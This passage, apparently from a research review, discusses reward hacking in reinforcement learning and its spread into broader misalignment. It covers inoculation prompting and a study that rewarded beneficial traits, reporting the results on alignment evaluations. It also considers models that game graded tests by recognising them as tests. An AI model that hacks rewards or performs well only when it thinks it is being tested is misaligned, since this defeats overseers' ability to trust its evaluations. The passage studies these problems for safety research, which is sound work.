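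Inoculation does nothing about the hacking itself, which can be harmful when an agent has access to real systems. The annotator of *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* objects that changing the wording of a prompt is not a real fix. That is too dismissive of such a large effect, but the explanation for the effect is still uncertain. If hacking led to broader misalignment because the model was disobeying, strictly forbidding it during training should make the misalignment worse. When Yudelson and Ivanov tried this, their models obeyed briefly and then went back to hacking, but they became no more misaligned, and their reasoning never mentioned the prohibition. Højmark and colleagues also cite work in which inoculation still led to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

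**Rewarding good behaviour.** Since a bad trait can spread from narrow training, a good one might as well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They had a model generate realistic conversations in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation tested one of fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had its own grading criteria. They replaced 5 percent of an ordinary RL mix with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that received the same amount of ordinary RL.

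The new model did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations of alignment and benefit to users, by 9.1 percentage points on average over all 53. Of the improvements, 30 were statistically significant, and 3 evaluations became significantly worse. Two further runs help to explain the gain:

- **Health only.** With all the added conversations drawn from health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, most of them unrelated to health. On programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which still leaves a lot of hacking.
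- **Same conversations, different reward.** When the reward was for general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly. With the original reward, seven did. The gain therefore came from what was rewarded, not from the conversations themselves.

The new model was also harder to steer towards harm. A prompt that asked for bad medical advice lowered the ordinary model's average score by 0.251 and the new model's by 0.119. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the new model lost 0.08 on a general test of misalignment, compared with 0.36 for a model from before RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't separate the effect of the added conversations from that of RL in general.

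Nearly all this evidence comes from graded tests, and a reward-seeking model could also pass more of them after learning that graders favour honesty and caution. The fall in reward hacking makes this explanation less likely, because the apparent grader in those tasks rewards the hack, but doesn't rule it out for a model that recognises the task as a test. Researchers could check by giving the trained model Højmark and colleagues' documents, which describe the grader as preferring task completion to honesty, and seeing whether the model stays honest.
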